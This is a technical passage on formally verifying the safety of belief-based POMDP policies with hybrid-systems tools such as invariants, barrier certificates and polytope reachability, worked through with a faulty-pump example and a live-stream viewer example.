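# Hybrid systems methods for verifying the safety of policies that act on beliefs

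## Hidden states, beliefs and hybrid systems

Hybrid systems verification is a field of computer science and control theory that aims to prove that a system combining continuous quantities with discrete switches never enters a dangerous condition. The applications surveyed in *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) are physical, such as collision avoidance for aircraft, cruise control and surgical robots. Since 2018, a line of papers has applied the same techniques to beliefs, which are the probability estimates that an automated decision-maker keeps about facts it cannot observe. When a policy chooses an action based on a belief, that action determines which rule updates the belief next. The policy and belief therefore form a hybrid system, with several modes of motion and a rule for switching between them.

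### A pump that may be faulty

In this example, a pump is either working or faulty at any hour, but its state can't be observed directly. Each hour, a sensor reads either alarm or quiet. It reads alarm in 80% of the hours when the pump is faulty and 10% of the hours when it is working. A human or automatic operator can either run the pump or repair it, and each action takes an hour. Running a working pump has a 5% chance of breaking it, while running a faulty pump leaves it faulty. Repair fixes a faulty pump 90% of the time and doesn't harm a working one.

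A model of this form is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six parts: a finite set of hidden states, a probability distribution over the starting state, a finite set of actions, the probabilities $T(q,a,q')$ of moving from state $q$ to state $q'$ under action $a$, a set of observations, and the probabilities $O(q,a,z)$ of observing $z$ in state $q$ after action $a$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Planning problems add a reward for each pair of state and action. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) traces the approach to operations research. The handbook chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists robot navigation, medical treatment planning and spoken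 dialogue systems among later uses of POMDPs.

The operator cannot know the state but can compute the belief, which is the probability distribution over states given every action and reading so far. For the pump, the belief reduces to one number, the probability $b$ of a fault. Suppose the pump has just passed inspection, so $b = 0$, and the operator keeps it running. By Bayes' rule, $b$ rises to 0.30 after one alarm and to 0.80 after a second alarm in the next hour. The order of the readings also affects $b$, which is 0.10 after an alarm followed by a quiet hour and 0.34 after a quiet hour followed by an alarm.

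The belief $b$ is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, because two histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions for everything that can follow. An operator who has $b$ therefore doesn't need the log of past readings. With $n$ hidden states, the belief is a list of $n$ non-negative numbers that sum to one. The set of all such lists is the belief simplex, which has dimension $n-1$. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that for a linear system with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter's running mean and covariance are the belief.

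A policy is a map $\pi$ from beliefs to actions. "Run while $b$ is below 0.5, otherwise repair" is a policy for the pump. Safety then becomes a limit on the belief. If $Q_u$ is the set of unsafe states and $\lambda$ a chosen threshold, the requirement is

$$\sum_{q \in Q_u} b_t(q) \le \lambda,$$

either at one chosen time or at every time $t$. This limits the probability of danger given the record of readings, and it leaves open what the hidden state actually is. A pump with $b = 0.05$ may be broken. If the numbers in the model are right, it is broken in one case out of twenty with that belief.

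### How planning and learning produce policies

The threshold of 0.5 can come from comparing expected payoffs over one hour. Let an hour of running earn 1 if the pump works and lose 1 if it is faulty, and let repair earn 0. The expected payoff of running is then $1 - 2b$, a straight line that crosses zero at $b = 0.5$. An operator who looks one hour ahead runs the pump below that point and repairs it above. Looking further ahead produces more lines, one for each contingency plan worth considering, and the best achievable value at any belief is the highest line there. With more than two states, the lines become flat surfaces, which the POMDP literature describes by *alpha-vectors*. Each vector has an associated action, so the policy divides the simplex into regions with flat boundaries and applies one action throughout each region. There can be more or fewer regions than actions.

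Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impractical, and over an unlimited horizon it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Point-based planners therefore compute values only at a finite sample of beliefs. Ahmadi and colleagues object that this gives no safety guarantee, because nobody can tell whether the probability such a planner computes is above or below the true one.

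Reinforcement learning reaches a policy by trial and error. In one design, Bayes' rule gives the belief, and a neural network maps it to an action. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller judged learning on belief states promising for small problems but limited in large ones, where computing or even storing the full belief is intractable, so they turned to approximate beliefs. In another design, a recurrent network takes in the raw readings and carries an internal state from step to step, which may or may not encode something close to the Bayesian belief. Planning can also produce a policy with its own memory. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra showed in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1996) that solving a POMDP sometimes yields a controller with finitely many memory states. A verifier examines flat-sided regions of the simplex for a planner's policy, regions of more complicated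 shape for a network that takes the belief as input, and a memory whose relation to the belief is unknown for a recurrent network.

### Hybrid systems and switched systems

*The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) defines a hybrid system as a dynamical system with both discrete and continuous components. Its first example is a thermostat, where the continuous component is the temperature $x$ and the discrete component is the heater, which is either off or on. When the heater is off, the temperature falls according to $\dot{x} = -0.1x$, and when it is on, the temperature follows $\dot{x} = 5 - 0.1x$. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The heater may turn on once the temperature drops below 19 and must turn on before it falls below 18. It may turn off once the temperature rises above 21 and must turn off before it rises above 22.

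Without switching, the room would cool towards 0 degrees under the "off" rule and warm towards 50 under the "on" rule. Only the switching keeps the temperature between 18 and 22. The model allows the heater to come on at any temperature between 19 and 18, so one starting temperature leads to infinitely many possible runs, and a proof has to cover them all.

A switched system describes the same idea more simply, using several update rules, called modes, and a rule that selects which mode applies at each moment. Under *arbitrary switching*, any sequence of modes may occur. If the heater can turn on or off at any time, a room that starts at 20 degrees can reach any temperature strictly between 0 and 50. Under *state-dependent switching*, the current state determines the mode, as with a thermostat that heats only below 20 degrees. (In Henzinger's thermostat, the mode at 20 degrees depends on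 whether the heater was already on.) The *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* allows each mode to use either a differential equation, in which time is continuous, or a difference equation, which advances the state in steps.

A belief changes in discrete steps but takes continuous values. For the pump, "run" and "repair" are the modes, and the sensor reading is an outside input that the operator does not control. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2018) treats the belief as a system under arbitrary switching when no policy is given, so a proof about it holds for every policy. If a policy is given, the paper treats the switching as state-dependent, and the proof can be much sharper but holds only for that policy.

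### Reachability, invariance and stability

A state is *reachable* if it can occur on some run from a given start. Doyen and colleagues define a hybrid system as safe when no reachable state is unsafe. For the pump under arbitrary switching, no limit $\lambda$ below 1 on the belief $b$ holds for every policy. If an operator never repairs the pump and four alarms occur in a row, $b$ rises to 0.30, 0.80, 0.97 and then 0.997, and further alarms can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

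A set is *invariant* if no run leaves it once inside. Under the policy that repairs when $b \geq 0.5$, two checks prove that the interval from 0 to 0.9 is invariant. If the belief is below 0.5, the pump runs, and the worst reading, an alarm, leads to a belief of at most 0.899. If the belief is between 0.5 and 0.9, the operator repairs the pump, and even an alarm afterwards leaves $b$ below 0.45. A pump whose belief starts in the interval therefore meets the limit $\lambda = 0.9$ at every future hour, whatever the sensor reads. The proof does not require listing the reachable beliefs. In *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems*, Alur (2011) describes the general form, an *inductive invariant*, as a property that every initial state has, that no unsafe state has, and that every transition preserves.

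*Stability* means that runs settle down, or at least that the effect of their starting point fades. The thermostat never settles at one temperature, but two rooms on the same heating schedule draw together, because the difference between their temperatures halves about every seven units of time in either mode. This fading is the more useful property for beliefs, since new readings keep moving them. If two monitors watch the same running pump, one starting from $b = 0$ and the other from $b = 0.45$, their beliefs differ by 0.16 after one quiet hour and by 0.04 after two. A wrong initial guess then does limited harm, which matters because designers often have to invent the starting belief.

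Authors use the terms "reachability" and "eventuality" differently. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, reserves "reachability" for showing that some run reaches a desired target, and "eventuality" for showing that all runs do.

### Testing, soundness and over-approximation

An alternative is to simulate the system many times. Prajna considers simulation of limited use for hybrid systems, since the continuous state can take infinitely many values and a finite set of runs may miss an unsafe one. In the pump example, suppose the belief starts at $b = 0$ and the sensor gives an alarm followed by two quiet hours, three times over, and then two more alarms. The belief stays below 0.5 for ten hours, so the policy never orders a repair, and in the eleventh it jumps to 0.89, well above the 0.80 that two alarms produce in a fresh pump. These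 readings have a probability of about 1 in 35,000, so a batch of ten thousand simulated runs would miss them about three times in four. Even if $n$ runs produce no failures, the failure probability could still be as high as roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence, and the runs give no information about starting beliefs that were not tested.

One could in principle list every case for a fixed deadline and a single starting belief. But with two actions and two readings, the number of cases quadruples each hour and reaches about a trillion after twenty hours.

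A verification method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if it proves every safe system safe. No algorithm for general hybrid systems is sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate. Alur notes that the safety problem is undecidable outside classes with severely restricted dynamics, such as timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks. Most tools are sound but incomplete because they use an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and is easy to compute with. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. For the pump, the interval from 0 to 0.9 is an over-approximation. It contains every belief reachable from $b = 0$, of which there are at most countably many, as well as uncountably many beliefs that never occur.

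The drawback is that a failed proof doesn't show whether the policy is safe. If the limit had been 0.85, the interval could not have shown whether the policy breaks it, and the eleven readings above were needed to show that it does. In an example from the 2019 preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, the proof failed because of the method. The example concerns a viewer whose interest in a live stream is low, medium or high, and asks whether the belief could ever assign probability 1 to high interest. Simulated runs never reached that belief, but an over-approximation built from degree-one polynomials included it and so could not rule it out. The preprint reports that the set computed with degree-three polynomials excluded it.

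### From embedded controllers to beliefs

Formal models that combined state machines with differential equations appeared in the early 1990s. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) credits the most popular of them, the hybrid automaton, to Alur, Courcoubetis, Henzinger and Ho. According to Alur, HyTech was the first tool to compute the reachable sets of such automata automatically. It represented these sets as unions of polyhedra. Later tools over-approximated the reachable sets in order to handle richer dynamics, and by 2011 one of them, SpaceEx, could analyse a helicopter controller with 28 dimensions. In 2005, Prajna avoided computing reachable sets by using barrier certificates, which are functions whose level sets separate all possible runs from the unsafe region. He searched for them by convex optimisation.

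This line of work first dealt with beliefs in the study of privacy. In *Privacy Verification in POMDPs via Barrier Certificates*, Ahmadi, Wu and colleagues (2018) considered an intruder who watches a system's actions and tries to infer whether it is in a secret state. Privacy holds if the intruder's belief in the secret states never exceeds a threshold. The paper treats that belief as a switched system with the observed actions as modes, an idea it credits to earlier work by members of the same team, and applies barrier certificates to it. The July 2018 paper on uncertain POMDPs considered the decision-maker's belief instead of an intruder's. It allowed the model's probabilities to lie anywhere in given intervals, and its test case was a Mars rover sampling rocks. In *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* (October 2018), the modes are the examples that a teaching algorithm shows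 to a learner.

Ahmadi, Jansen, Wu and Topcu combined these results into a general treatment in a 2019 preprint and its 2020 journal version, and added the over-approximation of reachable beliefs. In parallel, Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) worked on constructing policies rather than checking them. In *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, they used barrier functions either as a standalone controller or as a safety filter that corrects an existing policy's actions, and tested the method in a high-fidelity simulation of several different robots. The preprint's case studies were much smaller: the viewer with three levels of interest, and a learner with sixteen possible hypotheses on a four-by-four grid.

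## The belief update as a switched system

The pump's belief was a single number that Bayes' rule updated each hour. With more hidden states, the same calculation uses matrices. It has a linear part, which control theory handles well, and a division, which causes most of the difficulties.

### Predict, weight, divide

Let $T_a$ be the matrix whose entry in row $q'$ and column $q$ is $T(q,a,q')$, the probability that action $a$ moves the system from state $q$ to state $q'$. Each column sums to one, because the system has to end up somewhere. For each observation $z$, let $D_{a,z}$ be the diagonal matrix with the likelihoods $O(q',a,z)$ along its diagonal. Multiplying a belief by $T_a$ predicts the state after the action. Multiplying the result by $D_{a,z}$ weights each state by how well it explains the observation, and dividing by the total makes the entries sum to one again:

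$$b_t = \frac{M_{a,z}\, b_{t-1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top M_{a,z}\, b_{t-1}}, \qquad M_{a,z} = D_{a,z} T_a .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. This sum is the probability of observing $z$ after taking action $a$ at belief $b_{t-1}$.

For the pump, with the working state listed first, an hour of running that ends in an alarm has the matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0.95 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.095 & 0 \\ 0.04 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

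If the pump is known to be working, the belief is $(1, 0)$, which this matrix turns into $(0.095, 0.04)$. The entries add up to 0.135, the probability of an alarm, and dividing the second entry by that total gives a fault probability of 0.30.

Papers write the formula in different ways. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) uses transition matrices whose rows sum to one, so the transpose appears in its update. A more important difference is that *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) makes each observation depend on the state before the transition, so the weighting comes before the prediction. Under that convention, a first alarm from a pump known to have been working an hour ago carries no information, and the fault probability rises only to 0.05.

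*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* writes the update as $b_t = f_a(b_{t-1}, z_t)$, where the action $a$ is the mode and the observation $z_t$ is the input. A model with two actions and three observations has six matrices $M_{a,z}$, but a policy chooses only between the two actions. The environment supplies the observation, with a probability that depends on the hidden state. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, as Ahmadi and colleagues allowed in 2018, each mode becomes a family of maps.

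### The linear form

Multiplying a belief by a positive constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the division can wait until the end. Without it, the update is a product of non-negative matrices:

$$\sigma_t = M_{a_{t-1},z_t} \cdots M_{a_1,z_2}\, M_{a_0,z_1}\, b_0, \qquad b_t = \frac{\sigma_t}{\mathbf{1}^\top \sigma_t}.$$

The vector $\sigma_t$ is the *unnormalised* belief. For a given sequence of actions, its entry for state $q$ is the probability of obtaining the whole record of observations and being in $q$ at time $t$. The entries sum to the probability of the record. For a pump that starts in working order, two alarms give $\sigma_2 = (0.0090, 0.0358)$, so that record has a probability of 4.5% and leaves a fault probability of 0.80. The order of readings matters because matrix products depend on the order of their factors.

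The linear form makes it easy to follow a whole set of starting beliefs. If one starting belief is a mixture of two others, its unnormalised belief stays the same mixture of theirs at every step. Normalising shifts the proportions towards the starting belief that gave the record higher probability, but the result still lies on the line segment between the two updated beliefs. The update therefore maps segments to segments, and it maps a polytope, the flat-sided solid spanned by finitely many corners, to the polytope spanned by the updated corners, provided the observation has positive probability at each corner.

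Linearity does not reduce the analysis to one matrix at a time. The long-run growth of a single matrix applied repeatedly depends on its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) warns that a product may fail to shrink to zero even when all its factors have spectral radii uniformly below one. A two-state example in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* contains such a pair. Its action $a_1$ keeps the state, its action $a_2$ moves to the other state, and the observation $z_i$ reveals that the current state is $q_i$. For $a_2$, the matrices are

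$$M_{a_2,z_1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_{a_2,z_2} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A system that changes state at every step cannot give the same reading twice in a row, so the matrix for each reading squares to zero and has spectral radius zero. But if the readings alternate, the belief switches forever between certainty in one state and certainty in the other, and its entries still sum to one. A method for switched systems therefore has to consider sequences of modes and inputs.

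Most records become less probable with every step, so a computer that multiplied the matrices without rescaling would eventually round $\sigma_t$ to zero. The 2017 paper rescales the vector at each step, which keeps the calculation numerically stable and returns the vector to the simplex. In exact arithmetic, the calculations with and without rescaling give the same belief.

### Observations of zero probability

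The division fails when the denominator is zero. Let $c_{a,z}(q) = \sum_{q'} O(q',a,z)\,T(q,a,q')$ be the probability of seeing $z$ next if action $a$ starts from state $q$. The denominator is the average of these numbers, weighted by the belief:

$$\mathbf{1}^\top M_{a,z}\, b = \sum_q c_{a,z}(q)\, b(q).$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is zero exactly when the belief puts all its weight on states from which $z$ cannot follow. These beliefs form a face of the simplex, such as a corner or an edge, and Bayes' rule gives $0/0$ there.

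The journal version of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* describes the numerator and denominator of the belief update as "linear and positive functions" of the belief. But in its own two-state example, the denominator can be zero. If the state is certainly $q_1$, keeping the state and then observing $z_2$ has probability zero. The problem is more widespread in *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching*, where the current hypothesis determines the learner's answer, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. Its main theorem requires an inequality to hold for every observation at every belief, including combinations for which the next belief does not exist.

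A condition on the next belief should be required only for observations that the model allows, that is, for every action $a$, every belief $b$ in the relevant set and every observation $z$ with $\mathbf{1}^\top M_{a,z}\, b > 0$. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the excluded steps cannot occur in the model, although they can occur in reality if the model or the starting belief is wrong. Mehta similarly states the normalised formula only "almost surely", meaning outside a set of records with total probability zero. The unnormalised belief is defined for every record and is the zero vector for an impossible one.

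Assigning a value to the undefined cases would not make the update continuous. Suppose an action leaves each of three states unchanged, and an observation rules out $q_1$ but is equally likely in $q_2$ and $q_3$. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $s \in [0,1]$, the belief $(1-\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon s,\; \varepsilon(1-s))$ then becomes $(0,\; s,\; 1-s)$. Beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty about $q_1$ can therefore be updated to any point on the opposite edge, depending on $s$. A numerical method that needs a margin can exclude observations with probability below some $\delta$. However, over $\tau$ steps with $|Z|$ possible observations, a run meets an excluded observation with probability at most $\tau |Z| \delta$, and the proof has to add that amount to its error.

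If every likelihood is positive, the denominator is at least the smallest likelihood, so every update is defined at every belief. The pump satisfies this condition because both of its readings have positive probability in every state.

### How a policy divides the simplex

Each region where a policy applies a single action has its own mode. These regions can have any shape in general, but a planner's alpha-vectors give them flat sides. If $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ are the vectors and $V(b) = \max_i \alpha_i \cdot b$ is the value, vector $i$ gives the highest value on

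$$R_i = \{\, b : (\alpha_i - \alpha_j)\cdot b \ge 0 \text{ for all } j \,\}.$$

Each inequality keeps the beliefs on one side of a flat boundary, so $R_i$ is a convex polytope. Krishnamurthy credits Sondik with the theorem that a problem with finitely many actions and observations and a fixed deadline always has an optimal policy of this form. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on a planner that samples beliefs, explains that when rewards are discounted and there is no deadline, finitely many vectors can approximate the optimal value as closely as desired. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) still describes this representation as standard. A verifier should work with the vectors that the deployed policy uses, since their regions may differ from those of the exact optimum.

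The journal version of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* assumes that the regions are mutually exclusive and connected. Each polytope is connected, but several separate polytopes may have the same action, so the beliefs where that action applies may form a disconnected set. Neighbouring polytopes also share boundaries, where two vectors have equal value, so the policy needs a rule for ties. A proof that covers only one of the tied actions may miss the one the implementation takes. With a fixed deadline, the optimal regions generally change with the number of steps left, so the switching depends on time as well as on the belief.

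The number of regions can become very large. According to Krishnamurthy, planning one step further ahead turns $m$ vectors into as many as $|A|\,m^{|Z|}$ before the planner removes those that are never best. With two actions and three observations, a single vector can become 2, then 16, 8,192 and about 1.1 trillion. Some problems have much simpler policies. Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which the actions can be numbered so that the optimal action never decreases as the belief increases. With two states and two actions, the policy then reduces to one threshold, as in the pump rule.

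Inside a polytope, and for a given observation, every entry of the next belief is a ratio of two linear expressions in the present belief. The *closed loop*, meaning the belief dynamics with the policy in place, is therefore *piecewise linear-fractional*. This form keeps questions about the next step linear. To ask which beliefs satisfy $g \cdot b_t \le h$ after action $a$ and observation $z$, one can multiply both sides by the positive denominator and obtain

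$$(g - h\mathbf{1})^\top M_{a,z}\, b_{t-1} \le 0 .$$

The set of beliefs in one region that an observation moves into another is therefore also flat-sided. Repeating the calculation keeps the sides flat, but the number of pieces can multiply at every step.

### Arbitrary and state-dependent switching

A proof under arbitrary switching covers even policies that use random numbers, a clock or a neural network, because each of them produces some sequence of actions. It is also the only kind of proof that stays valid after the policy is retrained, without any new checks. Its weakness is that it must cover action sequences that no sensible policy would produce.

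A proof for one fixed policy can establish more than a proof under arbitrary switching, as the two-state example shows. Its policy keeps the state when $b(q_1) \le \varepsilon$ and changes it otherwise, for some $\varepsilon < 1$. The first observation reveals the state. If it is $q_2$, the policy keeps it from then on, and if it is $q_1$, the policy moves to $q_2$ at the next step. After at most two steps, the belief assigns probability 1 to $q_2$ and stays there. Arbitrary switching also allows the sequence that always changes the state, which makes the belief alternate forever. The requirement that the system eventually remain in $q_2$ therefore holds for this policy but cannot be proved under arbitrary switching.

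Even with a fixed policy, the next observation can vary. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* states that a given policy removes all non-determinism and partial observability and leaves a Markov chain. This is correct if the observations follow the model's probabilities, because the current belief then determines the distribution of the next one. A worst-case proof doesn't use those probabilities, so it must cover every possible observation. The underlying state also remains hidden, because the chain's states are beliefs. In the two-state example, a program can list every belief the chain reaches, since there are at most three: the starting belief and certainty in each of the two states. But most models can produce new beliefs at every step.

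State-dependent switching also adds jumps. Each mode is continuous wherever its denominator is positive, but two nearly equal beliefs on opposite sides of a boundary go through different updates. A method that assumes a continuous closed loop therefore has to treat the boundaries separately.

### A viewer with three levels of interest

The live-stream example in the 2019 preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* is small enough to work through by hand. The viewer's interest is low ($q_1$), medium ($q_2$) or high ($q_3$). At each step the broadcaster either continues without advertisements ($a_0$) or shows them ($a_1$). The table gives the transition matrices $T_{a_0}$ and $T_{a_1}$.

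| Next level | $a_0$, from low | $a_0$, from medium | $a_0$, from high | $a_1$, from low | $a_1$, from medium | $a_1$, from high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each column gives the probabilities of a viewer's next interest level given the current one, so it sums to one. A viewer with low interest stays at that level with probability 0.8 without advertisements and 0.5 with them. For a viewer with high interest, the corresponding probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6.

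The broadcaster sees only the number of "likes" in a time interval. The model gives this number a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, with a mean of 2, 4 or 6 depending on the level of interest. It groups the counts into three observations, whose likelihoods do not depend on the action.

| Observation | Likes | Low interest | Medium interest | High interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
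| $z_1$ | 0 to 3 | 0.8571 | 0.4335 | 0.1512 |
| $z_2$ | 4 to 6 | 0.1383 | 0.4559 | 0.4551 |
| $z_3$ | 7 or more | 0.0046 | 0.1106 | 0.3937 |

The observation $z_2$ hardly helps to distinguish medium from high interest, whereas $z_3$ is 3.6 times as likely under high interest as under medium and 86 times as likely as under low. Every likelihood is positive, so all six updates are defined at every belief. Each observation has a probability of at least 5.4%, whatever the belief and action.

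The policy shows no advertisements when $b(q_1) + b(q_2) \le 0.5$, that is, when the probability of high interest is at least 0.5, and shows them otherwise. The preprint's equation and figure both give this rule, but one sentence contradicts it. That sentence prescribes advertisements when the probability of low or medium interest is below 0.5, and no advertisements when the probability of high interest is above 0.5, although these two conditions are equivalent. The preprint also first describes a viewer who is known to start with low interest, but its analysis starts from the uniform belief $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$.

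Under the uniform belief, low and medium interest together have a probability of 0.67, so the policy shows advertisements. If $z_3$ is then observed, the predicted probability of high interest is $(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3$, and weighting it by the likelihood gives $0.3 \times 0.3937 = 0.1181$. Dividing by the total of the weighted values over the three levels, 0.1602, gives an updated probability of 0.737. The belief has crossed the boundary, so the policy stops the advertisements for the next step. The table shows both steps, with rounded figures, when the second observation is also $z_3$.

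| Step | Operation | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Uniform belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1 | Predict with $a_1$ | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 1 |
| 1 | Weight by $z_3$ | 0.0015 | 0.0406 | 0.1181 | 0.1602 |
| 1 | Divide | 0.010 | 0.253 | 0.737 | 1 |
| 2 | Predict with $a_0$ | 0.132 | 0.326 | 0.542 | 1 |
| 2 | Weight by $z_3$ | 0.0006 | 0.0360 | 0.2135 | 0.2502 |
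| 2 | Divide | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.854 | 1 |

The prediction in the second step lowers the probability of high interest from 0.737 to 0.542 because interest tends to fade. The new observation then raises it to 0.854. The product of the two totals, 0.040, is the probability of seeing $z_3$ twice from this start.

A single $z_3$ does not always stop the advertisements. Applying the linear condition for the next step to the matrix $M_{a_1,z_3}$ shows that a belief in the advertising region crosses the boundary exactly when

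$$b(q_2) \le 1.52\, b(q_1) + 7.51\, b(q_3).$$

A broadcaster who is certain of medium interest fails this test, because one $z_3$ raises the probability of high interest only to 0.37 and the advertisements continue. The condition divides the advertising region along a straight line, as expected from the general argument. The jump at the policy's boundary is small. After $z_3$, the belief $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$ leads to a probability of high interest of 0.820, and beliefs just across the boundary lead to about 0.798.

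Two steps under this policy produce up to nine beliefs, one for each pair of observations, compared with up to 36 under arbitrary switching. For a given pair of observations, the extra beliefs differ little from the policy's. If $z_3$ occurs twice, the probability of high interest is between 0.843 and 0.859 for all four possible pairs of actions. The observations change this probability far more, since two readings of $z_1$ under the policy leave it at 0.056. Over these two steps, a proof for every policy would therefore be almost as precise as a proof for this one. For the pump, by contrast, the limit of 0.9 depends entirely on the repair rule.

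## Computing the set of reachable beliefs

With a single starting belief, a program can build the reachable belief set by brute force. It applies the update for every allowed action and observation, then repeats this for each resulting belief. In the viewer example, the advertising policy fixes the action at each belief, so each belief has up to three successors, and there are up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ beliefs after ten steps. If the broadcaster may choose either action freely, each belief has six successors, and the number rises to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. Storing those takes about 1.5 gigabytes. Storing the beliefs after twenty such steps would take almost 90 million gigabytes. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that the planning literature calls this growth the curse of history.

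Different records sometimes lead to exactly the same belief, and the program then needs only one copy. In the two-state example from *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, removing duplicates leaves at most three beliefs under the given policy, so the search ends. In most models, beliefs are often similar but rarely identical. If the program drops a belief because a similar one is already on the list, it is no longer sound unless the proof accounts for the difference.

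### Propagating polytopes

Working with regions of the simplex avoids a long list of individual beliefs, because one region can represent any number of them. The method relies on the fact, noted earlier, that updating a polytope only requires updating its corners.

To prove this, fix an action and an observation, and let $M$ be their matrix and $f$ the normalised update. Let the polytope have corners $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and let $c_i = \mathbf{1}^\top M v_i$ be the probability of the observation at corner $i$. Assume that every $c_i$ is positive. Any belief in the polytope is a mixture $b = \sum_i \mu_i v_i$, and $M v_i = c_i f(v_i)$ by the definition of $f$. Therefore

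$$f(b) = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i c_i\, f(v_i)}{\sum_j \mu_j c_j} = \sum_i \nu_i\, f(v_i), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\mu_i c_i}{\sum_j \mu_j c_j}.$$

The weights $\nu_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, so $f(b)$ lies in the polytope spanned by the updated corners. Conversely, any mixture of the updated corners with weights $\nu_i$ is the update of some belief in the original polytope, namely the one with $\mu_i$ proportional to $\nu_i / c_i$. The image is therefore exactly the polytope spanned by the updated corners. (Some of them may lie inside it and no longer be corners.)

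The argument also covers corners where the observation is impossible. If $c_i = 0$, the entries of $M v_i$ are non-negative and sum to zero, so $M v_i$ is the zero vector and adds nothing to the numerator. The program can therefore drop that corner. In the earlier example where an observation ruled out $q_1$, the image is then the whole edge between $q_2$ and $q_3$.

A reachability computation then has five steps:

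1. Describe the starting beliefs as a polytope, by listing its corners. A single belief is a polytope with one corner.
2. Cut the polytope along the policy's boundaries, so that one action applies to each piece. New corners appear where a boundary crosses an edge. Beliefs on the boundary go into both pieces, which covers either way of breaking ties.
3. Update the corners of each piece for every observation that is possible there.
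4. Discard new pieces that lie inside old ones. If too many pieces remain, replace several of them with one polytope that encloses them all.
5. Stop if a piece contains an unsafe belief, or if every new piece lies inside the set already covered. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new pieces.

Under arbitrary switching, there is nothing to cut, and step 3 uses every action. If the policy is a neural network, step 2 has no short list of flat boundaries and needs reachability tools made for networks.

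If the computation stops because nothing new appears, the accumulated set is invariant and contains every belief reachable at any time. If it finds an unsafe belief without using enclosing polytopes, that belief is reachable, and the program can trace it back to a starting belief and a record of observations. If it did use enclosing polytopes, the unsafe belief may be one of the extra beliefs they add, which never occur. Without them, however, new beliefs often keep appearing and the computation never stops.

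### Bounds for the viewer example

The preprint of *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* needed polynomials of degree three to show that the broadcaster can never become certain that the viewer's interest is high. We can answer the same question by hand by updating the three corners of the belief simplex, which represent certainty of low, medium and high interest. Every belief lies in the simplex, so the next belief lies in the triangle spanned by the updated corners. The table gives the probability of high interest at each updated corner.

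| Action and observation | From certain low | From certain medium | From certain high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisements, $z_1$ | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.380 |
| No advertisements, $z_2$ | 0.226 | 0.116 | 0.752 |
| No advertisements, $z_3$ | 0.728 | 0.334 | 0.924 |
| Advertisements, $z_1$ | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.260 |
| Advertisements, $z_2$ | 0.307 | 0.126 | 0.697 |
| Advertisements, $z_3$ | 0.689 | 0.368 | 0.911 |

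Each entry of the belief is a linear function, so its largest value on a polytope occurs at a corner. The largest number in the table, 0.924, is therefore an upper limit on the probability the broadcaster assigns to high interest after any update, whatever the policy and starting belief. The viewer's actual interest can still be high at any time. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), which deals with discounted rewards, uses the term "one-step beliefs" for updated corners like these.

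The bound of 0.924 is loose for a broadcaster who starts from the uniform belief, because only one who is already certain of high interest can reach it. If $z_3$ occurs at every step under the given policy, the probability of high interest starting from the uniform belief rises to 0.737, 0.854, 0.887, 0.897 and 0.899 over the first five steps, and approaches 0.8998. The probability of five $z_3$ readings in a row is about 1 in 1,200.

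Further updates close the gap from above. Whatever the starting belief, the probability of high interest is at most 0.906 after two steps, 0.901 after three and 0.900 after four, rounded to three digits. For the uniform start, a single invariant set gives nearly the same limit at all times. Consider the beliefs that satisfy

$$b(q_1) \ge 0.002\, b(q_3) \quad\text{and}\quad b(q_2) \ge 0.109\, b(q_3).$$

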